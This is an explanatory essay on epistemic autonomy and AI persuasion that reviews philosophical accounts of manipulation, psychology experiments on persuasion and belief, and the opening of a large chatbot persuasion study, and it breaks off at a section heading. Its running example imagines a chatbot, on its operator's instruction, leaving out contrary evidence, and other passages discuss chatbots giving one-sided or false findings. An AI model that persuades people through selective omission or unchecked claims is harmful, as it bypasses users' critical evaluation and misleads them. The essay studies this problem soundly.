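# Epistemic autonomy and AI persuasion: how AI-generated content gets past critical evaluation

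## What epistemic autonomy is, and what it means to bypass critical evaluation

Epistemic autonomy is a person's capacity to form and revise beliefs by assessing reasons and sources for themselves. The idea comes from philosophy, where it appears in debates about education, propaganda and the authority of experts. It now matters in practice because chatbots supply arguments on almost any question, often to people who have no independent way to judge them.

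Suppose Ruth's town will soon vote on closing its main street to cars. She is undecided, and she cares most about whether the closure would help or hurt the shops. She asks a chatbot, which lists ten findings from other towns, including more people on foot, fewer empty premises and higher takings in the cafés. Ruth reads them, asks about parking, gets a sensible answer and decides to vote for the closure. Nobody has threatened her and, as far as she can tell, nobody has lied to her, but it is harder to say whether she made up her own mind.

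Such a chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that developers train to produce text. The model first learns to predict how a passage continues by processing an enormous body of writing. Developers then use post-training to shape its behavior, including which instructions it follows, what tone it takes and which requests it declines. Within the limits set by that training, a system such as ChatGPT will generate an argument that eating meat is wrong and, on request, another that it is morally unproblematic, as the philosopher McKenna observes in *Sophistry on Steroids?*. Ruth's chatbot could probably also have produced ten findings against the closure.

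### Thinking for oneself with other people's help

Kant told his readers to use their own reason, which can be read as a demand for self-sufficiency. Ruth cannot meet that demand, because she has never counted pedestrians in another town or seen a shopkeeper's accounts, and she is not going to. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, begin from Kant's call and ask whether anyone should want that kind of autonomy. Epistemic egoism, in its extreme form, is a refusal ever to take another person's word as a reason for belief; weaker forms accept it on restricted terms. Bracker and van Woudenberg reject both the extreme and the weak version. Egoism would be a handicap in ordinary life, since people get most of what they know about medicine, history or the next town from somebody else.

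In its place, Bracker and van Woudenberg propose four features, each a matter of degree: figuring things out oneself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own cognitive competences, and believing conscientiously. In their example, Agnes uses Grammarly, software that corrects writing. Her autonomy is minimal if she is nine years old but remains high if she is a professional editor, presumably because an editor can tell a good correction from a bad one. Ruth's autonomy would likewise be higher if she were a retail economist who knew which of the ten towns resembled hers. They also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which a person keeps up an illusion of competence while growing dependent on the tool.

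Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, similarly holds that the point of epistemic autonomy is to weigh what others say by asking whether there is reason to trust them and whether what they say makes sense. Expanding these two questions gives the three checks that make up critical evaluation: whether the claims in a message are true, whether they support the conclusion, and whether the source deserves trust. Influence bypasses critical evaluation when it changes a person's belief or choice without the person making every check the case called for.

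Nobody checks everything, and someone who takes a pharmacist's word about a dose has good reason to trust the pharmacist's training and position. Ruth has less reason to trust the selection of those ten findings. She does not know who or what chose them, and interested parties have every reason to give a one-sided answer to the question.

A person can lose autonomy even if nobody takes away their freedom. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) defines epistemic agency as the control people exercise over forming and revising their beliefs. Coeckelbergh borrows the case of Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and later learns that no scientific evidence supports what she came to believe there. She can in principle drop the belief, but this becomes harder if her social media feed shows her only people who agree with it, or if an AI system presents a correlation between skin colour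 and success without explaining its causes. A propagandist might arrange this deliberately, but Coeckelbergh argues that it can also happen when nobody intends it.

### Coercion, deception, persuasion, manipulation

Coercion is the easiest to distinguish. If Ruth's employer threatened to cut her hours unless she backed the closure, she would have a practical reason to comply but no new evidence about the shops. Deception means trying to cause a false belief. An operator who has the chatbot invent a survey of traders deceives Ruth even if she examines the survey carefully.

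In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) adopts a standard definition of persuasion from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe: a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, where that person has some measure of freedom. This definition excludes failed attempts and changes of mind that the speaker caused by accident.

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by making someone's reasoning depart from standards they would accept. Philosophers disagree about whether the influencer must intend this, and Graff (2025) traces the dispute in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*. Robert Noggle holds that manipulators try to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions diverge from ideals that the manipulators themselves take to be correct. Marcia Baron considers manipulativeness a vice, a wrong attitude about how far to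 steer other people. Both accounts require an influencer with a mind. Graff doubts that they fit influence by algorithm, because a company may produce an effect that no individual in it foresaw, and the claim that an algorithm itself has intentions is highly controversial.

One repair, which Graff takes from Pepp and colleagues, is to count an influence as manipulation only if its tendency to have that effect helps explain why it occurs. Graff thinks this is a step in the right direction but hard to apply to systems whose outputs nobody can explain. He prefers to ask whether the influence predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and whether the influencer could have refrained. McKenna takes a more conservative approach to persuasive AI, treating the system as a technology and looking for intentions in the people who deploy it.

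Suppose Ruth's chatbot favoured the closure only because enthusiastic reports outnumbered sceptical ones in the text it drew on. On Noggle's account, nobody manipulated her. But she may still have changed her mind without making a check she needed to make, and this kind of bypass can happen without anyone being to blame.

### Whether honest argument can wrong the listener

Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that rational persuasion can threaten the audience's autonomy. Many writers on the ethics of influence treat it as the innocent alternative to everything above, because someone who offers only reasons leaves the audience free to decide. Mitchell and Douglas begin by granting these writers a strict definition. A rationally persuades B if A intentionally brings B to adopt an attitude only by giving B reasons, and B adopts it because of those reasons.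 A reason here is a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude, and A must state it openly. An invented survey or a subliminal image therefore does not qualify.

They then list features that plausibly make influence wrong: it interferes with autonomy, induces a mistake, treats the target as less than an equal, causes harm, or comes from someone without the standing to exert it. Each makes an act wrong *pro tanto*, meaning wrong unless other considerations outweigh it. They ask whether persuasion that meets the strict definition can have any of these features. In their clearest example, Charles wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. Daphne has just seen that it is closed but wants him to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window says so, and that none of the regular customers he spoke to today mentioned a closure.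 Each statement is true and is evidence that the shop is open. Charles reasons correctly from them to a false belief, as Daphne intended.

The same structure works on a large audience. Mitchell and Douglas imagine a climate-change denier who gathers real but unrepresentative evidence online and publishes only that. They answer the objection that weak evidence would convince hardly anyone by arguing that a small share of a vast audience is still many people, and they cite a study by van der Linden and colleagues. Participants in the study saw a petition rejecting human-caused climate change, signed by 31,000 supposed scientists, along with the information that 97% of climate experts accept that humans are causing climate change. The effects of the two cancelled out. The study is a slightly awkward illustration because it measured participants' beliefs about the scientific consensus rather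 than about the climate itself, and because a petition by "supposed" scientists is a doubtful example of honest evidence.

Their other two cases concern audience and standing. A politician who talks to each group only about the policies that group will like can leave all of them with a mistaken picture of him. An acquaintance who presses arguments on a pregnant woman deciding about an abortion, before she has had time to think, oversteps even if the arguments are sound. The complaint about standing hardly applies to Ruth, because she asked for advice. It would apply better if the ten findings had appeared unrequested while she was looking up something else, such as bus times.

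Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, explains why tailoring arguments to an audience misleads it. In his example, a candidate named Peter uses only evidence-based arguments but shows each voter just the ones likely to work on that voter. Listeners ordinarily assume that a speaker will be as informative as the exchange requires, a norm that the philosopher Paul Grice described. Voters therefore wrongly take what they see to be more or less Peter's whole case. Mitchell rejects the defence that no campaign message can contain everything, because targeted campaigns repeat themselves constantly and Peter could have used the repetitions to show voters his other arguments.

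Daphne knows that the shop is closed, whereas Breakey considers a more sympathetic persuader, who believes what she argues for. In what he calls rational manipulation, a speaker sincerely holds a thesis but knows of a fact that the listener might count as important evidence against it. The speaker deliberately omits this fact for fear that it would mislead, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Suppose the council officer who commissions Ruth's chatbot is convinced that the closure will help the shops. He also knows of a similar town where takings fell after a closure, but he blames a flood for the fall. Worried that voters will misread the case, he has the chatbot leave it out.

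Breakey thinks the officer wrongs Ruth. Telling her about the omission would have undone its effect, so the officer cannot claim she consented to it. He has substituted his judgement for hers on the point where she might have disagreed. Her new belief is also fragile, because she has never seen the evidence most likely to change it. If she later learns of the omission, she will have reason to distrust him on other things. Ruth had no sign that anything was missing, so the officer is not excused by the fact that she could have looked elsewhere. The possibility that he is right does not excuse him either, because people who plan to manage others' beliefs are prone to the same biases as everyone else, including overconfidence in their own reasoning.

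The exceptions are broad, though. A speaker short of time may leave things out, and nobody expects a salesperson or an opposing lawyer to make the other side's case. If the chatbot said it spoke for the campaign for closure, Ruth could discount what it produced or go elsewhere. A general-purpose assistant that looks like a neutral reference work is a harder case. Breakey holds that rational manipulation remains possible where expectations are unclear, and they are unclear for this kind of assistant.

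McKenna has a different worry about persuasive AI. He chooses a favourable case, in which AI systems give genuine reasons for conclusions their operators endorse, and thinks that a person convinced by those reasons has not been irrational. Someone who becomes less confident in a tax policy after meeting good arguments is updating on new evidence. People often judge an argument by its source, but humans also lie and make mistakes, and McKenna sees no general reason to trust AI systems less. Talking to an exceptionally well-informed friend would be better than talking to a chatbot, though few people have such a friend for every subject.

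McKenna worries about who controls the supply of arguments. He compares AI persuaders to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for a fee and would argue whichever side the client wanted. Public debate depends on what he calls a "marketplace of arguments", which should offer a fairly representative sample of the case on each side. Producing arguments used to take time and labour, but a company that runs a leading LLM can produce huge numbers of them within minutes. Very few companies can build such a model, so a handful of firms could determine which arguments most people encounter.

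Some of the disagreement among these authors is about terminology. Mitchell and Douglas call a selective but truthful case rational persuasion that can still be wrong, while Breakey calls his version manipulation. McKenna says that a historian who presents only flattering facts in a neutral style may be engaged in rational persuasion but is still "clearly being manipulative". The authors disagree more deeply about where the problem lies. Mitchell and Douglas look mainly at what a persuader does to a particular listener. Marin (2024), in a reply titled *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, locates the problem in the setting. A person reading about diets online cannot judge how strong the competing reasons are, so the outcome may depend on which side presented its reasons first.

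The positions differ on a case in which one firm gives every voter in the country accurate arguments, does not mislead by omission, and sincerely believes its conclusions. Breakey would have little to object to, and Mitchell and Douglas perhaps not much more. McKenna would still object, because one firm would control the balance of arguments that everyone hears.

### Three ways past evaluation

Ruth's evaluation could have failed at different points, and the remedy depends on where.

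She may not have examined the content at all. Perhaps she skimmed the reply, saw ten items with figures in them, and took the quantity as a sign of quality. More time or attention might have changed the result.

Or she read every item and saw correctly that together they favoured the closure, but some of the items were false. She did not know that three of the towns had never closed a street. An LLM can produce such errors without its operator intending it to. Thinking harder about the same text would not have revealed them; she needed to compare it with something outside the conversation.

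The remaining failure is harder to see. Ruth examines the content, all ten findings are true, and each does support the conclusion, but the selection favours one side. A little probability theory shows how much can go wrong. Let the question be whether the closure would raise the shops' takings, and let Ruth start at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Give each finding a ratio of 1.2, which is weak. A result that turns up 60% of the time when closures help shops and 50% of the time when they don't would have that ratio. By Bayes' rule Ruth multiplies her starting odds by the ratio for each finding, assuming that the findings are independent of one another once the truth of the claim is fixed:

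1 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

Odds of 6.2 to 1 correspond to a probability of 6.2/7.2, or about 86%, so ten weak findings have moved her from undecided to fairly confident.

This is the right answer if the findings reached Ruth as a fair sample. But suppose the speaker was looking for favourable findings, and there are enough studies that a determined search would turn up ten this strong for either side, whatever the truth. Then Ruth has learned only that a speaker who wanted ten favourable findings produced ten, which was certain to happen whether or not the closure would help the shops. The likelihood ratio for the whole presentation is therefore 1, and her odds should stay at 1 to 1, or 50%. Checking every finding against its original study would not reveal the mistake, because each one would match.

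Most real cases lie between these extremes. If the speaker could always find ten favourable results when the closure helps, but only 60% of the time when it doesn't, hearing them should multiply Ruth's odds by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which takes her to roughly 63%. An advocate's evidence therefore carries some weight when it was hard to find. The easier it is to assemble a presentable case for anything, the less the existence of such a case should move anyone. Omitting evidence also affects Ruth's estimate. If a complete search would have found ten results in favour and four of equal strength against, the four would cancel four of the ten. The odds would then be 1.2⁶, or about 3, and the probability 75%. A speaker who leaves out the four takes Ruth to 86%.

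The calculation also bears on McKenna's claim that a person convinced by a chatbot's arguments is simply responding to evidence. If Ruth has good reason to think that the reply reflects the research fairly, she can reasonably end up at 86%, even if she is wrong about the reply and therefore about the shops. But that figure is unreasonable if she knows that the reply came from an arguer for hire. This is the condition McKenna's comparison with the Sophists describes, and under it a string of good arguments may deserve almost no weight. Ruth did not check the source, and in particular how these ten findings, rather than others, reached her.

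### Measuring a persuasive effect

Experimenters cannot directly observe a belief forming, so they compare groups. They typically assign people at random to a chatbot conversation about some issue or to a control condition, such as a conversation about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' averages, in percentage points. If people who discussed the street closure with a chatbot average 58 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 8 points. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would usually produce is evidence that the conversation caused it. Many studies also ask for a rating beforehand, which makes the estimate more precise.

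An average shift of eight points could mean that everyone moved by eight points, or that one person in ten moved by eighty while the rest stayed put, so it does not mean that the chatbot converted 8% of the participants. The figure also doesn't show how the change came about. A fair summary of the research, an invented survey and a true but one-sided list could each produce an eight-point effect, but only the first would leave Ruth better prepared to vote. To tell them apart, researchers also need to measure something else, such as the accuracy of the chatbot's claims or whether the change lasts after participants hear the other side.

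## How people judge messages, and what too much information does to that judgement

If Ruth took the length of the chatbot's list as a sign of its quality, she used a shortcut that psychologists have studied for decades. They have examined when people weigh the arguments in a message and when they rely on something easier, such as who is speaking or how long the message is. Their findings are relevant to a common worry that chatbots can persuade people just by supplying more material than anyone could check.

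### Two models of persuasion

By the 1970s, research on persuasion had produced contradictory results. Attributing a message to an expert sometimes increased agreement, sometimes did nothing and sometimes backfired. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) explain the inconsistency by how much thought the audience gives to the message. They assume that people want to hold correct opinions but cannot examine everything they hear. Someone who hears a finance minister propose a tax reform could go to the library, consult tax lawyers and rework last year's return, or simply decide that the minister seems credible. Petty and Cacioppo call the more effortful approach elaboration, which means thinking about the content of a message in light of what one already knows and includes producing counterarguments.

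How much a person elaborates on a message depends on their motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the issue affects them or they feel responsible for the judgement, and some people enjoy thinking more than others. Ability depends on knowing the subject, understanding the message and being free of distraction. With enough of both, a person takes what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and the outcome depends on whether the arguments provoke mainly favourable or unfavourable thoughts. If either is missing, the person takes the peripheral route and relies on heuristic cues, which are surface features such as a speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo compare this person to a student who has not revised and picks option "b" because "c" has already come up twice. Ruth is motivated because she is about to vote, but she knows little about retail,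 so on their account she may have to rely on cues however much she wants to weigh the arguments.

Petty and Cacioppo expect central-route changes in opinion to last longer, withstand counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than peripheral-route changes, because people who work through an argument connect it repeatedly to other things they know. The new opinion and the reasons for it then come to mind more easily, and these people may also feel more confident for having thought about it. Opinions that depend on a cue fade unless something renews the cue, which is one reason advertisers repeat themselves.

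The central route does not necessarily lead to the truth. A parent working out whether their child is a delinquent may think hard but be biased toward one answer. Even impartial thinkers can go wrong if the information they are given is bad, and Petty and Cacioppo remark that experimenters can supply strong arguments "even if that requires fabricating information".

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model is largely similar. In systematic processing people evaluate the arguments, and in heuristic processing they apply rules learned from experience, such as that experts are usually right or that one tends to agree with people one likes. The rules save effort but are less reliable, so we would expect people to use them mostly when little depends on the answer. In a later version, published by Chaiken, Akiva Liberman and Alice Eagly in 1989, people keep thinking until they are as confident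 as they want to be, and both kinds of processing can happen at once. A cue can then affect how people interpret the arguments themselves. Chaiken and Maheswaran showed this in a 1994 experiment in which participants read a description of an answering machine. When the description was ambiguous, even participants with good reason to read carefully judged the machine partly by whether the description came from a respected consumer magazine or a discount store.

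Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had tested the original version on 183 American students. Each read an interview in which a university administrator argued either for sleeping much less than eight hours a night or for splitting the academic year into three terms. He first praised or insulted undergraduates, then later gave either two or six arguments for his position. Some students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different one.

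Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more when the administrator gave six arguments, and how likeable he was made no detectable difference. The other students were affected by how likeable he was, but the number of arguments had no significant effect on them. About ten days later, an experimenter phoned the students, pretending to conduct a campus survey. Opinion change had held roughly steady among those who had expected a discussion. Among the others who had read the likeable administrator's message, it had shrunk from 2.59 points to 1.65 on a 15-point scale.

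The result is often reported as clearer than it was. To show that involvement changes what people respond to, the two groups must differ from each other, but the direct tests found no significant difference. Chance alone would produce gaps at least as large about a quarter of the time. A second experiment, with 80 students, gave stronger evidence. It compared one argument from a likeable speaker with five from an unlikeable one. The likeable speaker moved uninvolved students 4.68 points, and the unlikeable speaker moved them 2.18. Involved students moved slightly more for the unlikeable speaker, but the difference was not significant.

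### Three arguments or nine

Chaiken treated the number of arguments as part of the content, but it could equally work as a cue. *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary, describes an experiment that Petty and Cacioppo designed in 1984 to separate these two roles. Students read a proposal to make final-year students pass an examination before graduating. The examination would start either the next year, in time to affect them, or ten years later. The message contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. Petty and Cacioppo had used a pretest to classify the arguments by strength and to match them on features such as how hard they were to understand. Afterwards the students rated the proposal on nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish, and listed their thoughts.

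When the proposed examination was ten years off, nine arguments persuaded students more than three did, and the quality of the arguments made little difference. When it was due the next year, quality mattered more than sheer number, which had no effect of its own. Extra strong arguments increased agreement among these students, but extra weak ones reduced it. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites the finding as support for a simple rule that a longer message is a stronger one. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a cigarette advertisement headlined "20 reasons", which might briefly impress a teenager who doesn't smoke simply by the number of reasons. A later experiment on the same proposal varied the numbers of strong and weak arguments separately and found that adding weak ones made the message less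 persuasive to involved readers.

The quantity cue is not very dependable. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports an experiment that raised involvement by letting students vote on their own final examination questions, then compared three arguments of moderate quality with nine. The number of arguments had no significant main effect on any measure. Chaiken's uninvolved students did not respond reliably to it either, although her averages differ in the same direction as Petty and Cacioppo's. Six arguments moved her uninvolved students roughly 0.8 points further than two did, and her involved students about 1.7 points further. Perhaps the cue has a real but weak effect, which a more vivid cue such as an insult easily overrides.

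These experiments also don't settle Ruth's case, because her difficulty is a lack of knowledge. They varied how much the students cared and whether they read three arguments or nine, but not how much they knew, and any student can judge an argument about examinations.

According to *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, when Petty, Cacioppo and their associates compared strong and weak arguments, they did not separate how well an argument supports the claim that a policy will have some effect from how desirable that effect would be. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied the two separately and found that texts were more persuasive when the effects they described were more desirable. A careful reader who prefers the "strong" version may therefore be responding to an attractive promise without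 having noticed better evidence for it. For example, "the closure will double the cafés' takings" is a more exciting argument than "the closure will raise them slightly", but may well be less credible.

Source expertise shows the same pattern as quantity. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, attributed the same examination proposal either to a national commission on higher education or to a class at a local high school. Students who would sit the examination were influenced more by the arguments, and the others more by the source. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) doubt that results like this require two routes. In their view, expertise and arguments are both evidence, so someone who relies on a speaker's expertise may simply be checking the source. They point out that the earlier experiments had usually described the source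 in a line and presented the arguments at length, so only motivated readers got through the arguments. When they made the information about the source long and complicated, involved participants were the ones who used it.

Attempts to replicate the main prediction have had mixed results. Many Labs 3, in which many laboratories repeated published experiments, did not reproduce an earlier finding that people who enjoy thinking respond more to argument quality. Luttrell, Petty and Xu reproduced it in 2017 with a revised procedure, and a further study at nine sites also found it, but the effect was much smaller. People who enjoy thinking are probably better than others at telling good arguments from bad ones, but by less than the classic papers suggest.

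### Distraction, and whether people believe before they check

If persuasion depends on people's ability to think about a message, then interfering with their thinking should change how persuadable they are. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976), in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, had students listen to a case for raising their tuition fees while noting where on a screen an X flashed up. The X either never appeared or appeared at rates from about once every fifteen seconds to once every three seconds. The message had two versions, one easy to argue against and one hard. As distraction increased, students agreed more with the easy-to-rebut version and less with the hard-to-rebut one.

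Distraction interrupts whatever a listener would otherwise have been thinking. It makes a weak message more persuasive, because the interrupted thoughts are mostly counterarguments, and a strong message less persuasive, because they are mostly approving. This limits the usefulness of flooding people with information, since someone with a good case would do better to let the audience think. In a later experiment, giving distracted participants more time to consider a message restored the influence of argument strength.

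If distraction increases persuasion by disrupting counterarguments, it should have little effect on people who have few of them. A University of British Columbia thesis, *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change* (1976), used a cultural truism, a belief so widely shared that hardly anyone has practised arguing about it. Distraction did not increase persuasion, which the thesis interprets as more consistent with the disruption of counterarguments than with rival explanations. However, the result would look the same if the distraction had failed to distract people, and the thesis recommends repeating the test on a topic that is not a truism.

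Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) argued in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* that people cannot understand a statement without at first believing it, and that rejecting it takes a further, effortful step. They credited the idea to Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes' view that a person can consider a claim before deciding whether to believe it. In one experiment, participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "a monishna is a star", and soon after each one were shown whether it was true or false. On some trials they then had to press a button when a tone sounded, which interrupted them while they were absorbing this information. Interruption hardly affected their later memory of the true statements, but correct answers about the false ones fell from 55% to 35%, and participants more often remembered these as true.

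In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone showed that the idea has practical consequences. Participants read crime reports, knowing that statements in black were true and those in red were false, and then recommended a prison sentence. The false statements made the crime seem either worse or less serious. Participants who could concentrate largely ignored them, recommending about seven years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and six when they made it seem less serious. The false statements had more effect on participants who also had to search for digits moving across the screen, who recommended about eleven years and six.

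Later work suggests that this does not hold everywhere. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, noticed that readers learn almost nothing from being told that a Gilbert-style statement, such as "a monishna is a star", is false. They used statements about people that were informative even when false, such as that a man owns a television, and interruption no longer made participants worse at remembering that the statements were false. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, found that people rejected false statements under cognitive load when they had solid knowledge of the subject. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013), in *Spinoza's Error*, found that participants who knew in advance how reliable each source was remembered true and false statements equally well.

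The automatic belief that Gilbert described seems to appear mainly when people have nothing to check a claim against. Ruth knows almost as little about pedestrian counts in distant towns as about Hopi vocabulary, so she may still believe claims about those counts automatically.

### Ease and repetition

People also tend to take processing fluency, the ease with which they read or understand a message, as a sign that the message is true. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background, and participants more often judged the legible ones true. Ease has some value as a guide, because familiar things are easier to read and people meet accurate statements more often than any particular falsehood. But it is not evidence of truth when a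 writer has made the text easy to read on purpose, and language models produce clear, orderly prose whether or not the content is right.

Repetition makes a statement easier to process and so makes it seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate plausible trivia on three occasions two weeks apart. The average rating of repeated statements rose from about 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new ones did not rise. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies in *The Truth About the Truth* and found a sizeable effect, given that repetition adds no evidence. It was about 0.39 standard deviations when they compared a statement's second rating with its first, and 0.49 when they compared repeated statements with new ones.

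Knowing that a claim is false does not reliably stop repetition from making it seem more true. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, repeated claims such as "a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots". Truth ratings rose even among participants who, on a separate test, knew what a kilt was. Repetition does not seem to have this effect on absurd claims. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that repeating the claim that the earth is a perfect square did not increase belief in it, though a single earlier exposure to invented news headlines made those headlines seem more accurate. Asking people to judge whether a statement is true when they first see it also helps. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) found that this prevented the effect when participants had the relevant knowledge, presumably because it made them use what they knew.

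When people pay little attention to a message, repeating it makes both strong and weak arguments more acceptable. But repetition can also help people evaluate a message: students who heard the same one three times in a row distinguished strong arguments from weak ones better than students who heard it once, because the extra hearings gave them more chance to think. If Ruth read ten differently worded versions of one point, the effect would therefore depend on how much she thought about them. If she didn't notice that they all made the same point, she would also mistakenly update her odds ten times on a single piece of evidence.

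### Are people easy to fool?

In *Truth-Default Theory* (2014), the deception researcher Timothy Levine argues that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction, or a warning from someone else. Without such a trigger, they may not even consider whether the speaker is honest. Levine considers this default sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and cooperation would be impossible if everyone demanded proof of everything.

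Some arithmetic shows why he may be right. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled studies covering more than 24,000 people who had tried to tell lies from honest statements without special aids. These judges correctly identified about 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. Suppose that a proportion *p* of the statements a person hears are honest. Someone who believes everything is then right *p* of the time, while a judge with these hit rates is right this often:

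0.61*p* + 0.47(1 − *p*)

If nine statements in ten are honest, the judge is right about 60% of the time and the believer 90%. Blanket trust beats this kind of case-by-case judgement whenever more than about 55% of statements are honest, assuming the hit rates stay fixed as the share of honest statements changes. Trusting by default goes wrong when honesty has become much rarer and nothing has alerted the listener.

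In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argue that people are less trusting than other accounts suggest, because they have an ordinary capacity, called epistemic vigilance, to screen sources and messages for error and deceit. Their argument is evolutionary. If speakers could regularly fool listeners, listening would stop being worthwhile and communication would break down. People therefore compare what they hear with what they already believe, look for signs that a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and assess the reasons given. Mercier adds in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that mass persuasion mostly fails. Kalla and Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments supports him. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

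Levine and Mercier disagree most sharply about what happens when claims arrive faster than anyone can check them. On Levine's account, speed alone need not make listeners suspicious, and it leaves them less chance to notice a contradiction or wonder about motives, so more false claims should get through. Mercier instead expects overwhelmed listeners to become more stubborn. He thinks that openness to new claims depends on the more sophisticated kinds of vigilance, and that people who cannot use them fall back on what they already believed.

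There is evidence for both views. Gilbert's interrupted readers resemble Levine's trusting listeners, while distraction weakened strong arguments, as Mercier would expect. Levine and Mercier can also both be right, but about different subjects. A voter has firm beliefs about the parties and can reject a claim that clashes with them, but Ruth has no beliefs about the towns on her list, so for the screening Mercier describes she has little to go on except the source. On either account, readers have little protection against a selection of true findings, which triggers no suspicion and contradicts nothing they know.

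### Too much information, and too little time

Information overload occurs when people make worse decisions because they receive more relevant information than they can process in the time available. Eppler and Mengis (2004), in *The Concept of Information Overload*, describe the usual picture as an upside-down U, in which decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. In research on AI persuasion, the amount of information has two aspects. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, and throughput is the amount of text a persuader can deliver in a given time.

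The upside-down U has been hard to demonstrate. The consumer psychologist Jacob Jacoby, whose experiments in the 1970s helped popularize the idea of overload, concluded in 1984 that shoppers could be overloaded but generally would not be, because they stop looking before they reach that point. The related claim that too many options make people choose badly or give up is also poorly supported as a general rule. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* and found an average effect of almost zero, with wide variation between studies.

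There is more direct evidence that hurry impairs people's judgement of truth. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, asked participants whether news headlines were accurate. Participants first answered within seconds while holding a pattern of dots in memory, then answered again with no time limit or memory task. After reconsidering, they believed fewer of the false headlines, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. Their belief in the true ones did not change.

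Sultan and colleagues (2022), in *Time Pressure Reduces Misinformation Discrimination Ability but Does Not Alter Response Bias*, measured discrimination, which is how well someone tells true headlines from false ones, separately from response bias, which is a general leaning towards answering "true" or "false". A simple accuracy score combines the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unhurried reader accepts 70 of 100 true headlines and 30 of 100 false ones. If hurry made this reader credulous, as we would expect from Levine's account, the figures might become 80 and 60. If it made the reader stubborn, as we would expect from Mercier's, they might become 40 and 20. Sultan and colleagues found that time pressure worsened discrimination but left response bias unchanged, which is more like a change to 65 and 35. Hurried participants therefore rejected more true headlines and accepted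 more false ones.

This counts against the strong version of either prediction, though the test is not quite fair to Levine. He argues that people in ordinary life seldom ask whether a message is true, but an experimenter who asks them to judge a headline has already raised that question. Ruth had no rating scale to prompt her to ask it about each of her ten findings.

Ruth was not timed either, which makes it hard to apply the headline experiments to a chatbot. She could read at her own pace and ask about parking when she liked. But if each finding takes five minutes to look up, checking a list that the chatbot wrote in seconds would take her most of an hour, and she might reasonably check two items and stop.

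If three of the ten findings are false and Ruth checks two at random, she has a 53% chance of catching at least one false finding, because the chance of missing all three is (7/10) × (6/9), or about 47%. Five checks would raise her chance to about 92%. Making the list longer hardly helps the persuader. If nine of thirty findings are false, two checks still catch at least one 52% of the time. But if Ruth only crosses off the false finding and keeps the rest, a longer list does leave her with more uncaught errors. If she instead takes one false finding as a reason to distrust the whole list, she can protect herself from a long list with almost as few checks as from a short one.

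## The 77,000-person experiment on what makes chatbots persuasive

Ruth's chatbot gave her ten findings, but it could have told her a story about a struggling shopkeeper, or asked her what she valued about the main street before arguing for anything. Researchers can test which approach works best by giving chatbots different instructions and comparing how far people's opinions move. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. It was probably the largest study of AI persuasion up to that time.

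The three experiments took place in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. They had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different individuals. Each participant rated a political stance from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then exchanged messages with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of that stance. They could stop after two exchanges without losing any pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the stance again, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 19 LLMs, 707 stances from across the political spectrum and more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, so the comparisons between methods will probably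 hold up better than the absolute figures.

### A conversation against a page of text

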